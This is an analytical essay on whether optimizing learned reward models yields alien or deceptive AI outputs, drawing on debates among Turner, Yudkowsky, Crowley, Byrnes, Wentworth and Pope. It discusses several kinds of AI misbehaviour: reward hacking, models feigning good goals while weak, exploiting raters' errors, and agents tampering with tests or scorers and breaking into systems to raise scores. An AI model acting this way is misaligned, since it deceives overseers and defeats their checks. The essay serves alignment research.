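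Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout in a personal capacity, thinks evolution is the wrong comparison for training. He prefers to compare training with how the brain's reward circuitry shapes a person's values during their life. He argues that a brain resembles a language model more closely than evolution does, because it is a network that starts out partly random, changes by local updates, and learns from prediction, from reward and from a great deal of language. He says this comparison leads to different conclusions, since people come to value things such as their friends and their work, and don't just chase whatever activates their reward circuitry.

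But people also come to like ice cream during their own lives, so Turner's comparison doesn't rule out the kind of taste Yudkowsky has in mind, though it does make an utterly alien taste seem less likely. Turner ranks both analogies below experiments on language models, and wants people to gather evidence instead of arguing by analogy.

### A chatbot classifies the smiley face

One small experiment of this kind started an argument in the comments on *Magical Categories*. Yudkowsky's essay had mocked the idea of building a chess player by training a neural network on sequences of winning and losing moves. Sixteen years later, a reader commented that this now worked, citing ChessGPT, a language model for chess, and Stockfish, a leading chess program that now uses a neural network trained on board positions. The reader thought the essay's main point still held.

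Turner replied that it did not. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea that simple words could convey all the behaviour people wanted from a machine, and Turner thought such words had turned out to work. Chess is weak support for that view, because its rules determine who has won even in games unlike any in the training data, and no such rules determine which new cases count as "happy" or "good".

Turner also objects to the essay's counting argument, holding that such arguments are invalid unless they account for the neural network's prior, or inductive bias. This is correct but limited, since Yudkowsky had himself said that the bias decides the matter. They disagree about how well the bias of real networks happens to suit us.

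Critics of counting arguments often point out that neural networks favour simple functions. This preference may not lead a network to the intended function, because many different simple functions can pass the same test, and a function that is simple for the network may look weird and complicated to us. In the story of the tanks, the wrong rule, about cloudy skies, was simpler than the right one.

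Turner then asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and it gave the answer that he and Yudkowsky would both give. This is evidence against a strong version of the essay's claim. Yudkowsky had written that our judgement of the molecular smiley face depends on our complicated values, and the model reproduced that judgement without anyone having labelled the case for it.

By then, people had been discussing molecular smiley faces online for well over a decade, nearly always as an example of what not to make. A language model may have been trained on some of those discussions and simply repeated a known answer. The essay was about cases that the training data doesn't cover, so a better test would use an imitation of happiness that nobody has written about.

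Paul Crowley raised a different objection in an exchange preserved on the LessWrong page *All of Paul Crowley's Comments + Replies*. He argued that the model was trained to produce outputs that people rate highly, not to maximise smiley faces, and that people would rate "no" highly. Yudkowsky would have expected any AI aimed at high ratings to answer this way, at least while it was too weak to take control of the process that rewards it. So Crowley thought it silly to present the answer as a refutation.

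Another commenter objected that Crowley was assuming that training produces models that seek reward, which Turner was known to dispute. Turner had argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about training methods such as PPO. These methods make rewarded actions more likely, but the network does not have to represent the reward or have it as a goal. If a developer rewards a policy for being polite, the policy may become polite without seeking reward, much as a child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to like sharing.

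Crowley accepted that language models may be more like animals, which follow habits that helped their ancestors reproduce and don't calculate how to have the most offspring. He called this a potentially interesting mistake in Yudkowsky's picture. But he couldn't see how it affected the smiley-face question, since a model with habits that earn high ratings would give the same answer as a model that wanted high ratings.

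The rejoinder came from Martin Randall, who pointed out that "outputs that human raters give high scores to" is itself a complicated category that depends on human values. If the essay is right, a machine should have as much trouble learning that category as learning what a smile is. Randall therefore read the essay as predicting that an AI trained for high ratings would produce text that fits its own version of the category, especially in unfamiliar situations. He summed up the prediction as "less like Claude, more like Sydney and Bing". (Sydney was the internal name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known in early 2023 for threatening users and declaring its love for them.)

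Crowley thinks a machine that can't work out what people would rate highly lacks capability, and Yudkowsky never expected powerful machines to lack that capability. According to Crowley, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what human values are, so that nobody would have to write them down. It is hard to make the AI aim at those values at all, and easier to make it aim at high ratings.

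Crowley and Randall are partly talking about different machines. Crowley means one that keeps learning and can therefore discover what raters like. Randall's point applies best to a category that training has fixed, like the one in the hard-wired recogniser of the design Yudkowsky first criticised. A reward model is also frozen while a policy trains against it. Reward models are better evidence of whether examples can convey "what raters score highly" than a chatbot's answers to questions about smiley faces.

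Reward models make the kind of mistake that Randall took the essay to predict. One gave a bonus to an assistant that thanked itself, a case that no rater had labelled. Another ranked "Sports bra" as the greatest thing ever. But policies trained against reward models have mostly exploited such errors by producing lists, padding and agreement, and few of these policies resemble Sydney. The reward models learned the category with many errors, most of them in cases that people also get wrong.

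Crowley's defence creates a problem for his own side, because if a machine that learned the wrong goal would still give the right answers while it is weak, those answers are not evidence of what its goal is. Another reader of *Magical Categories* went further, noting that a machine that counted smiles could expect almost all of them to come after it gained the power to copy faces. The few smiles it got by pleasing its programmers would hardly matter to it, and its main reason to behave well early on would be to deceive them. It might even avoid producing smiles in disturbing ways, to look as if it had understood.

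Turner accepts a similar point about testing a sufficiently strategic model with bad goals. Such a model could behave well in every situation it thinks evaluators can fake, and misbehave only in the others. None of this shows that today's chatbots have such goals, but anyone who relies on the possibility can't also claim that chatbots' answers, good or bad, support the argument.

### Goblins as paperclips

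Some people have argued carefully that the goblins in ChatGPT are a small case of the paperclip maximizer. They say the thought experiment depends on a modest mechanism, in which a system with a narrow goal finds an unintended shortcut, training reinforces the shortcut, and the behaviour continues where the goal never applied. With the goblins, the narrow goal was the reward for the Nerdy personality, the shortcut was mentioning creatures, and the behaviour spread to replies that had nothing to do with that personality.

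The argument's defenders offer this partly as an answer to a familiar objection, which holds that a paperclip maximizer would have to improve itself or build a more powerful successor to become dangerous. It would then face its own control problem, because the successor might override it, so a clever machine would hold back. The goblins spread through ordinary training, without a machine deciding to improve itself or build a successor. The defenders grant that this does not refute the objection on its own terms. They claim only that the mechanism they describe does not require a machine that acts strategically.

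OpenAI's account largely supports their claims about proxies and how proxies spread. It concerns a product with a very large number of users, so the effect isn't limited to toy models. They also rightly point out that mentions of goblins are easy to count, while a shift in how a model frames an ambiguous question, or in how often it calls a software tool, would be harder to notice. The goblins may therefore be the visible part of a larger problem, although nobody knows how much larger.

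Shared weights also carry good habits from one setting to another, so the spread of habits isn't a fault in itself. Developers rely on it when they train a model to be honest on a few thousand prompts and hope it will be honest on the rest.

The goblins also resemble paperclips less than the comparison suggests. In the usual version of the story, the machine makes paperclips because its makers asked for them, so paperclips are the goal itself. OpenAI never asked for goblins, which are closer to the molecular smiley faces because both stand in for something the makers did want.

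The argument leaves out most of what makes the maximizer frightening. The maximizer has a goal, which it pursues by different means as circumstances change. As far as anyone has reported, ChatGPT did not steer conversations towards goblins, plan how to mention more of them or try to get round the instruction against them. A habit of word choice explains everything in OpenAI's report. The maximizer also always pursues more of its target. OpenAI compared replies that contained creature words with replies that didn't, so its comparison can't show whether ten goblins would have earned more reward than one. If the bonus stopped at one, training did not reward filling the page with goblins.

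A goblin in a recipe also does the reader very little harm, whereas the maximizer harms people by taking resources they need. The defenders acknowledge that the catastrophic version of the story adds goals, planning and a drive to acquire resources. Critics usually object to those additions, so the goblins leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

### How little mundane text can change a belief

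Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the tiny-smiles argument is right, and then learns that a heavily trained policy writes mundane text. How far should that change their mind? Bayes' rule gives the answer once they have decided how likely mundane text was in each case. Let us say, with invented numbers, that its probability is 0.8 if the argument is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. Then:

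P(argument right | mundane text) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.4 / 0.875 ≈ 0.46

The probability falls from 50% to about 46%, a small change because the observation was likely whether or not the argument is right. Seeing alien text would have raised it to 80%, because such text has a probability of 0.2 if the argument is right and 0.05 if it is wrong.

Most of the work is done by the 0.8, and that number depends on how one reads the argument:

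| What the argument predicts | Chance of mundane text if it is right | Belief after mundane text | Belief after alien text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless text, recognisable or not | 0.95 | 50% | 50% |
| Some alien text, though rarely from today's training | 0.8 | 46% | 80% |
| Alien text from most heavy training | 0.2 | 17% | 94% |

Every row starts from 50% confidence in the argument and assumes a 0.95 chance of mundane text if the argument is wrong. People who agree about every experiment can still draw different conclusions because they read the argument differently. The lack of alien text shouldn't change the confidence of someone who holds the value reading, but someone who reads the argument as Randall does is nearer the bottom row and should now have much less confidence in it.

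A critic could fairly complain that choosing the top row is too easy after seeing the results. In 2008 nobody wrote down how likely a system trained on human approval was to produce bulleted lists, so we can't use the table to determine who predicted what. It can only keep people from switching between readings to fit the result, using the value reading when the text is mundane and the strangeness reading when it is odd.

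Developers weaken the evidence further when they discard runs that produce alien text. Suppose they discard half of those runs without reporting them. The probability of mundane text in the runs that outsiders see is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, if the argument is right, and 0.95/0.975, or about 0.97, if it is wrong. Belief in the argument falls only to about 48%.

Repeated observations would help if they were independent. With the original figures of 0.8 and 0.95, it would take 13 independent policies, all writing mundane text, to lower a probability of 50% to below 10%. But real policies are far from independent, because most learned from much the same human writing, many were trained under a KL penalty, and companies often start from one another's published models and methods. Another dozen readable chatbots may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

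## Would stronger optimization make the outputs alien?

The padding and flattery in chatbots' answers are little evidence of what a system would produce if it searched much harder for a high score. People who expect such a system to produce alien output often agree with their critics about today's models but disagree about how to extrapolate from them. One of their clearest exchanges was about pictures of human faces.

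### The most face-like face

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want leaves out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might repeat one perfect moment forever. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that this shows what happens when a whole component is missing, but gives little evidence about the small errors one would expect from a system trained on a lot of data.

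Grace compares learning human values to learning faces. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She showed eight unselected pictures from a website that generates faces, and all looked normal, though she had once seen a face there made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace thinks a person trying to write down human values from memory might forget boredom in the same way, but a machine learning from examples needn't.

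Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He granted that networks can work out what a face is, but said that if you ask one for the most face-like thing possible, the result doesn't look much like a human face.

Several people replied that an image generator turns random numbers into a picture that resembles its training pictures, without searching for the picture with the highest "face" score. One commenter set all the random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face.

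Soares's defenders thought this didn't address his argument. They argued that someone who wants an excellent essay wants the best one by some measure of quality, not the most probable one, which for a language model may be a single word repeated over and over. The measure then has to stay accurate while an optimizer searches for its errors, which is much harder than producing typical examples.

I think the defenders are right about this distinction.

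Generating normal faces shows that a network has learned what faces are like, but it doesn't show that a face classifier would withstand a search for the images it scores highest. One of Grace's supporters accepted this and took her to be claiming only that learned models of faces don't leave anything important out. The supporter also doubted that safe AI requires a scorer that can withstand every attack.

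Chatbot training combines the two tasks. The starting model resembles the face generator and the reward model resembles the classifier. Training pushes the policy towards higher reward, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Some image systems likewise steer a generator with a classifier's score. One of Soares's defenders argued that this works for faces because the generator was trained on so many of them. The defender predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce nightmarish faces if a classifier steered it towards them. Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment. The equivalent for text would be a request for something unlike the training data, such as a solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Staying close to ordinary text would then help much less.

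Ege Erdil pointed out another difference. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so a bad one is obvious, but they are much worse at recognising which plans will turn out well. A network trained on their judgements of plans would learn which plans look good to people, including some that are bad.

### What researchers got by maximising image scores

Research on image classifiers from the 2010s is relevant to Soares's claim about the most face-like image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for pictures that a classifier would label confidently. They found pictures that looked like television static or abstract patterns, which the networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The same year, Google researchers got something like static when they maximised a classifier's score without any other constraint, but recognisable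 fragments of objects appeared when they also required neighbouring pixels to be similar.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) got a very different result with a classifier that had undergone adversarial training. An ordinary classifier can change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this. For each training picture, a program finds a tiny alteration that makes the classifier do badly, and the classifier trains on the altered picture with the correct label. When Santurkar and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a blurry starting image to raise their classifier's score for a chosen category, they got recognisable pictures of things in that category.

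| Method | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Sample from a generator trained on faces | A normal face, with rare faults |
| Maximise an ordinary classifier's score | Static or abstract patterns |
| Do the same, but keep neighbouring pixels similar | Patterns with fragments of objects |
| Maximise the score of an adversarially trained classifier | A recognisable object |

The usual explanation is that ordinary classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that people can't see. These patterns help predict the label, but a tiny change can reverse them, so adversarial training makes the classifier rely on larger shapes instead.

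Both kinds of experiment maximised a learned score, but the pictures from the adversarially trained classifier were less strange than the static, so maximisation alone does not explain alien output. How a developer trains the scorer can evidently decide whether people recognise its high-scoring examples.

The result may not carry over to text. A small change to a picture is easy to define by how much each pixel changes, and it almost never alters what the picture shows. In text, adding "not" to "Take these tablets with alcohol" reverses the advice, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word without changing the advice. A developer would have to train the reward model to score paraphrases alike but change its score when "not" is added, and nobody can list all the paraphrases. Slight rewording was enough to make one reward model score the worse of two replies about drinking higher, so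 reward models don't yet have this kind of robustness.

The image search also started from a blurry image based on real pictures from the category and could move only a limited distance from it. People can tell at a glance whether a picture shows a dog, but even if a robust essay scorer's highest-scoring texts were recognisable essays, those essays could still be wrong.

### Byrnes on search

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects alien results from AI systems that choose their actions by reinforcement learning and search, where search means considering possible plans and predicting where they lead. These methods are meant to find whatever scores highest, including strategies the programmer never considered.

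In one of his examples, a student used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a player for five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The algorithm found a player that requested moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, and it won by default.

Byrnes expects that when the score comes from a learned model, the optimum will be "pathological craziness" far from the training data, and he illustrates this with the Google images from 2015. He also imagines paying a clever, resourceful person to spend years learning what makes an LLM judge give high scores. He thinks she would become an expert at jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) or find something even weirder.

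A developer could penalise plans that are too unlike the training data. Byrnes replies that this would also prevent the original ideas that make such a system worth building, so disappointed developers would sooner or later weaken the penalty. If he is right, the protection that a KL penalty gives today's chatbots may not last.

His argument explicitly leaves out current language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. He calls search and reinforcement learning a terrifying way to build AI, but he doesn't think disaster is certain. He thinks human brains work this way too, and most people aren't ruthless, so a safe design probably exists, although nobody knows it yet.

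The classifier of Santurkar and colleagues is a counterexample to the rule that a learned score has a crazy optimum. The noughts-and-crosses player is also weaker evidence of strangeness than it may seem. Nobody intended its winning strategy, but any programmer who hears about it understands it immediately, so an output can be unforeseen and worthless to the person who wanted it without being alien.

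### Wentworth on predicting the raters

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, is more worried about a scorer that learns its raters too well. He made this argument in an online debate between two invented characters. He wrote some of the pessimist's lines, but warned that he wouldn't necessarily say all of them himself.

The debate uses a distinction from Paul Christiano. A network trained to label pictures of apples might learn to recognise apples, or to predict what a person would label as an apple. The two give the same answers on ordinary photographs, but they can differ on a picture that contains only the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". If the person would take the money, a network that predicts people will answer "apple".

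Wentworth argues that raters' mistakes are not difficult to learn, so a more capable model will predict them better. His example is a simulated robot hand trained on people's judgements of short videos. It was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping. His opponent in the debate replied that the hand had learned only from rewards, whereas a language model first learns from a huge amount of human text. Wentworth thought this made the problem worse, because training on that text makes raters' mistakes easier to predict.

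Wentworth says chatbots don't bribe or threaten their raters because those methods don't work very well. He remembers a Boy Scout exercise in which one person in each pair had to persuade the other to open a closed fist. As he recalls, only two people succeeded. One paid a dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into thinking the exercise was over. He therefore expects models to exploit errors that raters don't notice. A model might repeat a falsehood that most people believe, cite sources that nobody has time to check, or recommend something whose harms appear years later.

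These examples are all ordinary text. A reader can only be misled by text they can follow, so if reward models become better at predicting their raters, their highest-scoring text may become easier to read and harder to distrust. Wentworth's argument is pessimistic about safety, but it gives no reason to expect the outputs to be pages of symbols.

Turner disputed the claim that better models must learn more of the raters' errors, citing, among other evidence, networks trained on handwritten digits with mostly wrong labels. Even with twenty random labels for every correct one, a network could learn to read the digits, provided the correct label was more common than any particular wrong one. Wentworth replied that when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. A network can learn the right answers despite scattered mistakes,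 but if raters make the same mistake most of the time, it will learn the mistake. Turner answered that frequent mislabelling is itself a regular error, and that it had hardly reduced accuracy until the wrong label became as common as the correct one.

They also disagreed about an OpenAI experiment in which a small model labelled data and a larger model learned from those labels. Wentworth made a rough estimate from the published graphs for language tasks:

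- The small model's labels were right about 60% of the time. The larger model disagreed with about 10% of these, which made it wrong on 6% of all questions.
- The labels were wrong about 40% of the time. The larger model agreed with about 70% of these, which made it wrong on another 28%.

By this estimate, the larger model was wrong on 34% of questions, and copied errors accounted for 28 of those 34 percentage points. Turner pointed out that larger models copied fewer of the wrong labels in the same results, which is compatible with copying being the main source of error at that size. But the experiment only tested how a model learns from flawed labels. It didn't train a policy to search for the remaining errors, and even a rare error matters if a policy can find it.

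Wentworth also criticised the evidence from over-trained summaries. Stiennon and colleagues measured quality by asking people which summaries they preferred. This method can reveal where the reward model departs from people's judgement, but not where that judgement is wrong. To find those errors, an experiment needs a better standard than the labels used in training, as OpenAI's did.

### Does a trained system look for the highest score?

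In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope wrote a reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. In the interview, Yudkowsky guessed that a model trained very hard to predict humans might come to like "tiny, little pseudo-things that meet the definition of human" but are much easier to predict. He called this a wild and unreliable guess. These pseudo-things are very similar to the molecular smiley faces.

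Pope denies that training a network on an objective usually gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He says language models predict text without having that as a goal. He compares this to water, which lowers its gravitational energy by flowing downhill but doesn't dig a deeper lake bed to lower it further. He adds that language models don't simply pick the easiest texts to predict when told in a prompt that they can influence their future training texts. He later conceded that he had overstated a similar point about people, whose brains may get some reward from predictable surroundings.

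He also draws a practical lesson from Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. People come to like it because they eat some and their brains reward them. Without that reward, the taste wouldn't develop. So he advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what they reward. That is a serious difficulty here, since a reward model that overrates strange text will reward a bad action without anyone intending it. But on his account, the policy has to write the strange text at least once before training can reinforce it.

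Turner's argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* leads to a similar conclusion. Every reward model has some highest-scoring text, but learning rewarded habits does not by itself make a policy search for it. The optimist in the debate with Wentworth compared this to a person who knows heroin would be intensely rewarding but avoids it because they don't want to become someone who craves it.

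This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a policy must be searching for the optimum, but it doesn't rule out drift. The summariser that learned to write "thoghtwise" almost certainly wasn't searching for the misspelling that the reward model would score highest. Training repeatedly reinforced what scored well, and that process can change a policy's outputs a lot even if the policy has no goal.

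Byrnes says that arguments like Turner's mostly concern training methods without search or planning, and he expects powerful AI to use both. He argues that people want systems that can carry out long and original plans, so if one method doesn't produce explicit goals, researchers will keep trying others until one does. This may be where his forecast differs most from Turner's. If future systems remain collections of trained habits, their odd behaviour will probably grow out of things they already do, but if they compare plans by a learned score, errors in that score become much more dangerous.

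Search doesn't require a policy with goals. Best-of-n sampling, for example, is a search, though only among texts the model was likely enough to write.

### Larger reward models and fresh labels

The optimist in the debate suspected that a larger reward model would eliminate the strange phrases in the over-trained summaries. The experiment's reward model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and image generators had lost many of their distortions as they grew. Gao and colleagues' curves fit this view, since larger reward models withstood more optimization.

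Making reward models larger hasn't removed the problem, though. Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found low-quality responses that scored highly even on a reward model with 340 billion parameters. When they added such responses to the training data, the new reward model was harder to exploit, and training policies against it was more stable. They trained their policy specifically to find errors, so the result shows that a very large reward model has them but doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

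Fresh labels can also correct a specific fault quickly. Movva and colleagues, for example, made a reward model safer by changing 1,000 labels. But fixing one fault may not fix others. When Lamparth and colleagues (2026) penalised length, their policy became more confident instead. Fein and colleagues (2026) found that some newer reward models no longer favoured long solutions to mathematics problems, but all five they tested still penalised honest expressions of doubt.

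Repeated rounds of labelling during training should remove nonsense faster than they remove errors the raters share. Raters can reject nonsense at a glance, but they may prefer a persuasive falsehood, and their label then makes the problem worse. This is an inference from how the process works, and none of these studies measured it directly.

The 2025 and 2026 results also don't show what the highest-scoring long text looks like, since exhaustive searches have covered only one-token answers. A larger reward model may give high scores to fewer alien texts, but a stronger search may be better at finding those that remain. Nobody has shown whether reward models or search methods improve faster.

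### Changing the score without changing the style

A capable system with access to tools might raise its score by interfering with whatever produces it, rather than by changing its text. Its outputs could then remain ordinary prose.

Byrnes imagines a machine that gets a reward whenever its supervisor presses an "approve" button. The machine could get the button pressed by being helpful or, if it were able to, by kidnapping the supervisor's children. The noughts-and-crosses player that crashed its opponent is a harmless version of the same thing, because it won by disabling part of the contest.

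Suppose an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's computers to find out how the test was scored. If no text reward model was involved, the break-in would not be evidence about what kind of prose scores highly.

Reading a system's answers may not reveal whether it exploited its scorer. A policy that can only write text has to earn a higher score through the text, so its exploits leave traces such as padding, flattery or odd words. An agent that can run programs might instead alter a test, read the scorer's code or influence the person who gives the rating, and its final answer could look exactly like an honest one. To detect this, a developer would need records of what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

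Yudkowsky's perfect smile recogniser fails in much the same way. Once the machine is powerful enough to act directly on people's faces, it no longer has to please them to make them smile, and its concept of a smile doesn't have to change.
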